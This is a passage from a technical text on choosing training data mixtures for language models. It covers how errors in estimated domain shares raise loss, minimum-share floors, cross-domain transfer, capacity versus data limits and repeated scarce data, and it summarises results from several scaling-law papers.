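With many components, each share is estimated from fewer messages. For K equally common components and n correctly labelled messages, the expected extra loss is about β/(2(1 + β)) · (K − 1)/n. With 64 topics, 1,000 messages and β = 0.5, the extra loss is about 1%, which fits the finding that Soup-of-Experts needs few samples for narrow domains. The approximation fails once many components receive no messages.

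Misjudging how hard the components are raises the loss about as much as misjudging their shares. If the loss on component k is A_k h_k^(−β), the best training share is proportional to (A_k π_k)^(1/(1+β)). This depends on A_k and π_k only through their product, so treating a component as half as hard as it is has the same effect as halving its share. In the example, a team that doesn't know the rarer component is twice as hard incurs 1.9% more loss.

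Experiments by Rolf and colleagues also suggest that the overall loss hardly changes over a wide middle range of training mixes. They varied the shares of two groups in each of five datasets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. In another test, they used 5,000 book reviews to predict the mix that would help the worse-off genre most. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% for a new training set of 40,000 reviews. The average loss over all reviews was still no worse than with equal shares or the population's own shares.

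The mix used in training may also differ from the one the team sets. In the experiments of *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), some tokens did not count towards the loss. A mixture that was nominally half mathematics had only 43.6% mathematics among the tokens that did count, and a nominal 12.5% became 9.9%. A six-point gap is as large as many errors in the estimated shares.

### Components estimated at zero

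The worst mistake is to estimate a share of zero for a component that is present. The corrected probability of that component is then zero for every message, and the log loss on each of its messages is infinite. In training, the component gets no data, and the power law again gives an infinite loss, although in practice the loss stays finite, at the level of a model that has had no training data from the component.

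Zero estimates are common when a component is rare. Suppose 1% of the messages are code, and the team has measured the running detector's error rates on 1,000 messages of each kind. The adjusted count then falls below zero about 23% of the time, however many unlabelled messages there are. A team that sets negative shares to zero would conclude in those cases that there is no code.

A minimum share prevents this. The team sets aside a small fraction ε and divides it equally among the K components:

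π̃_k = (1 − ε) π̂_k + ε/K

Every share is now at least ε/K, and the KL bound rises by at most −log(1 − ε), which is about ε. With two components and ε = 0.01, the minimum share is 0.5%. If the true share is 5% and the estimate was zero, the bound falls from infinity to 0.071. If the estimate was right, the precaution adds at most about 0.01.

The same applies to training data. When β is 0.5, reserving 1% of the data for a component that turns out to be absent raises the loss on everything else by about 0.5%. If the component's true share is 1%, the loss is 3.3% above the lowest possible with a training share of 1%, and 23% above it with a training share of 0.1%. A minimum of 1% for each of 100 components would use up all the data, so the team should fix the total reserve ε rather than the minimum for each component.

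Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues against giving every class a few examples. In his model, a learner masters a situation the first time it appears and learns nothing about it from other situations. He considers four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of what the learner will meet later. The last three columns give the chance that the learner has mastered the next situation it meets:

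| Training examples | Best training shares | Best mix | Copying the later shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 61.3% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% |

With very few training examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation, because an example of it would take the place of a more useful one. With five examples, giving the rarest situation 5% of the training mix as a precaution lowers the result only from 84.2% to 83.9%. Novikov adds that leaving situations out is no longer best if the learner can forget, because rare situations then need regular repetition.

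The model suits isolated facts better than topics with thousands of documents. Medvedev and colleagues analyse a similar case with more facts than training examples, where the frequency of the k-th most common fact falls as k^(−1.5). A thousand times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 10 with matched training and about 32 with the best mix.

### Components that share skills

The formula assumes that training on Python doesn't improve a model's C++. Real components share vocabulary, grammar and reasoning, so data from one can replace some of the data from another. The best mix could then be very different from the one the formula gives.

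Both Rolf and colleagues and Medvedev and colleagues allow for some sharing by adding a term to the loss that depends only on the total amount of data. This term is the same for every mix, so the best training shares don't change, and an error in them raises the loss by a smaller fraction. But the term covers only sharing that doesn't depend on which component the data come from, and Rolf and colleagues found exceptions in their data. In their skin lesion data, images from older patients improved the results for younger patients, but images from younger patients had almost no effect on the results for older ones.

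Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, measured such effects in language and image models. They fitted the loss on each target domain with

L = E + 1 / (Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each target. Because the sum runs over all training domains, code can lower the loss on a programming forum, and the target need not be in the training mix at all. With four to eight text domains, they needed about 10 to 20 different training mixes to fit the law. Fitted on small language models, it predicted the loss of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters with an average error between 0.3% and 4.5%, depending on the domain.

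In one experiment with four equally important domains, the best training shares were 34%, 17%, 32% and 17%. The simple formula gives 25% each if the domains are equally difficult. Differences in difficulty and the domains' effects on each other therefore moved the best shares by 7 to 9 points, about as much as a moderate error in the estimated test shares.

Shukor and colleagues then trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, from the same seven domains. Two of the mixes came from the fitted law, one for the lowest average loss over the seven domains and the other for the lowest loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset from outside them. CORE is a collection of language tasks:

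| Training mix | CORE, median | MMLU | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 40 |
| Best for the seven domains | 56 | 32 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 40 |
| In proportion to the tokens available | 52 | 25 | 43 |

The adjusted mix raised the MMLU score by up to 12 points but hardly changed the scores on several other tests. On the ARC challenge questions, the unadjusted mix did best. Much of the gain came from choosing a better target than the average of the training domains, so a precise estimate of that average would not have produced the same gain.

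*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a separate effect of every domain on every target task. In that paper, these effects alone determine the best mix for a task, so a team would need a new fit for each task it cares about.

Sharing can also change how fast the loss falls. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) studies a regression problem in which two domains follow the same rule but differ in how often each pattern occurs. If the second domain contains more of the patterns that are rare in the first, and the two datasets have suitable sizes, the loss on the first domain falls with a better exponent than with either dataset alone. Language models showed the same qualitative effect. Here the test data come entirely from the first domain, so the formula would put the whole training budget there, although a mixture does better.

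In most of these cases, small errors still raise the loss only slightly. The loss is flat at a smooth minimum, so near the best mix it rises with the square of the distance from that mix. But if the best mix leaves out a component entirely, the loss may not be flat there, and a small error can raise it in proportion to the error's size.

### Limited data and limited capacity

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) offer a theory of why the best training mix differs from the test mix. They assume that all domains need the same basic skills and that each also needs many rarer skills of its own. A model can hold only a limited number of skills, and it learns those that reduce the training loss most.

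If capacity were the only limit, the best training mix would be the test mix, because the model would then learn the skills that reduce the test loss most. For equally hard domains, the model divides its capacity roughly in proportion to h_k^(1/(1+b)), where b plays the role of β. The formula flattens the data in the same way, so applying it as well would flatten the mix too much. A wrong estimate raises the test loss by as much as it does when data is the limit. With b = 0.5 and a true mix of 80% and 20%, training on 70% and 30% raises it by 1.0%.

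When data are limited, the loss has a second part, which falls as a power of the number of examples from each domain. This part moves the best mix towards domains that are harder to learn. As the data grow and the model's size stays fixed, it fades and the best mix returns to the test shares. Novikov's best mix instead approaches equal shares as the data grow, because his learner can master any number of situations.

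A team often doesn't know whether capacity or data is the more important limit. In the example, the best training share for the rarer component is 20% if capacity is the limit and 28.4% if data are. A training share of 24% is about 0.2% worse than the best share in one case and 0.4% worse in the other, so a compromise is safe.

Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixes of 17 domains. Its average error in predicting the loss was 1.5%, against 2.2% for the law of Shukor and colleagues, and it used 85 fitted numbers instead of 595. They also fitted the theory on models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mix for a model with a billion. That mix gave the same final loss as one chosen with Shukor and colleagues' law, which had been fitted on much larger runs. The theory assumes that domains don't share their rarer skills,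 but real domains do. In a simulation, its predictions stayed accurate when up to 40% of these skills belonged to several domains.

### Components with too little data

The formula also assumes that the team can get as much data from each component as it wants. A rare language may have only 50 million tokens, so a larger training share means repeating the same text more. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 2,000 training runs in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Their main experiments tested models only on German, so they knew the test share exactly. With 50 million German tokens and unlimited English, the best German training share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million, which trained for longer. At these shares, both models read the German text about 20 times. With more repetition, they memorised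 it and their loss on new German text rose.

Sedova and colleagues also measured what a badly chosen mix wastes. They took the mix that each of four formulas recommended and found how much earlier the best mix would have reached the same loss. The table gives the share of training tokens wasted:

| Formula | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, in which repeated text loses value | 26% | 34% |
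| A different decay in the value of repeated text | 31% | 41% |
| All tokens alike, whatever their domain | 47% | 59% |
| Repeated text as good as new | 88% | 73% |

These figures are much larger than those in the earlier table, partly because the formulas could be far from the best mix, and partly because the loss falls slowly late in training. If β is 0.1, undoing a 1% rise in the loss takes about 10% more data. In experiments with two scarce domains, though, a wide range of repetition counts did as well as the best count would have with 10% less computing. Rough choices were therefore good enough as long as they took repetition into account.

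Teams often find the best mix of training data in a small run and use it in a large one. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues mixed about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia text with web pages and tested the model on Wikipedia text alone. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best web share in a run with a sixteenth of the tokens was 85 percentage points away from the best share in the full run. The short run repeated the Wikipedia text far less often, so a much larger share of Wikipedia text worked best. When they also cut the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, so that the number of repetitions matched the full run, the error fell to 10 points. This correction worked for models with 124 million parameters or more, but for the smallest, with 30 million, it raised the error from 25 points to 55.
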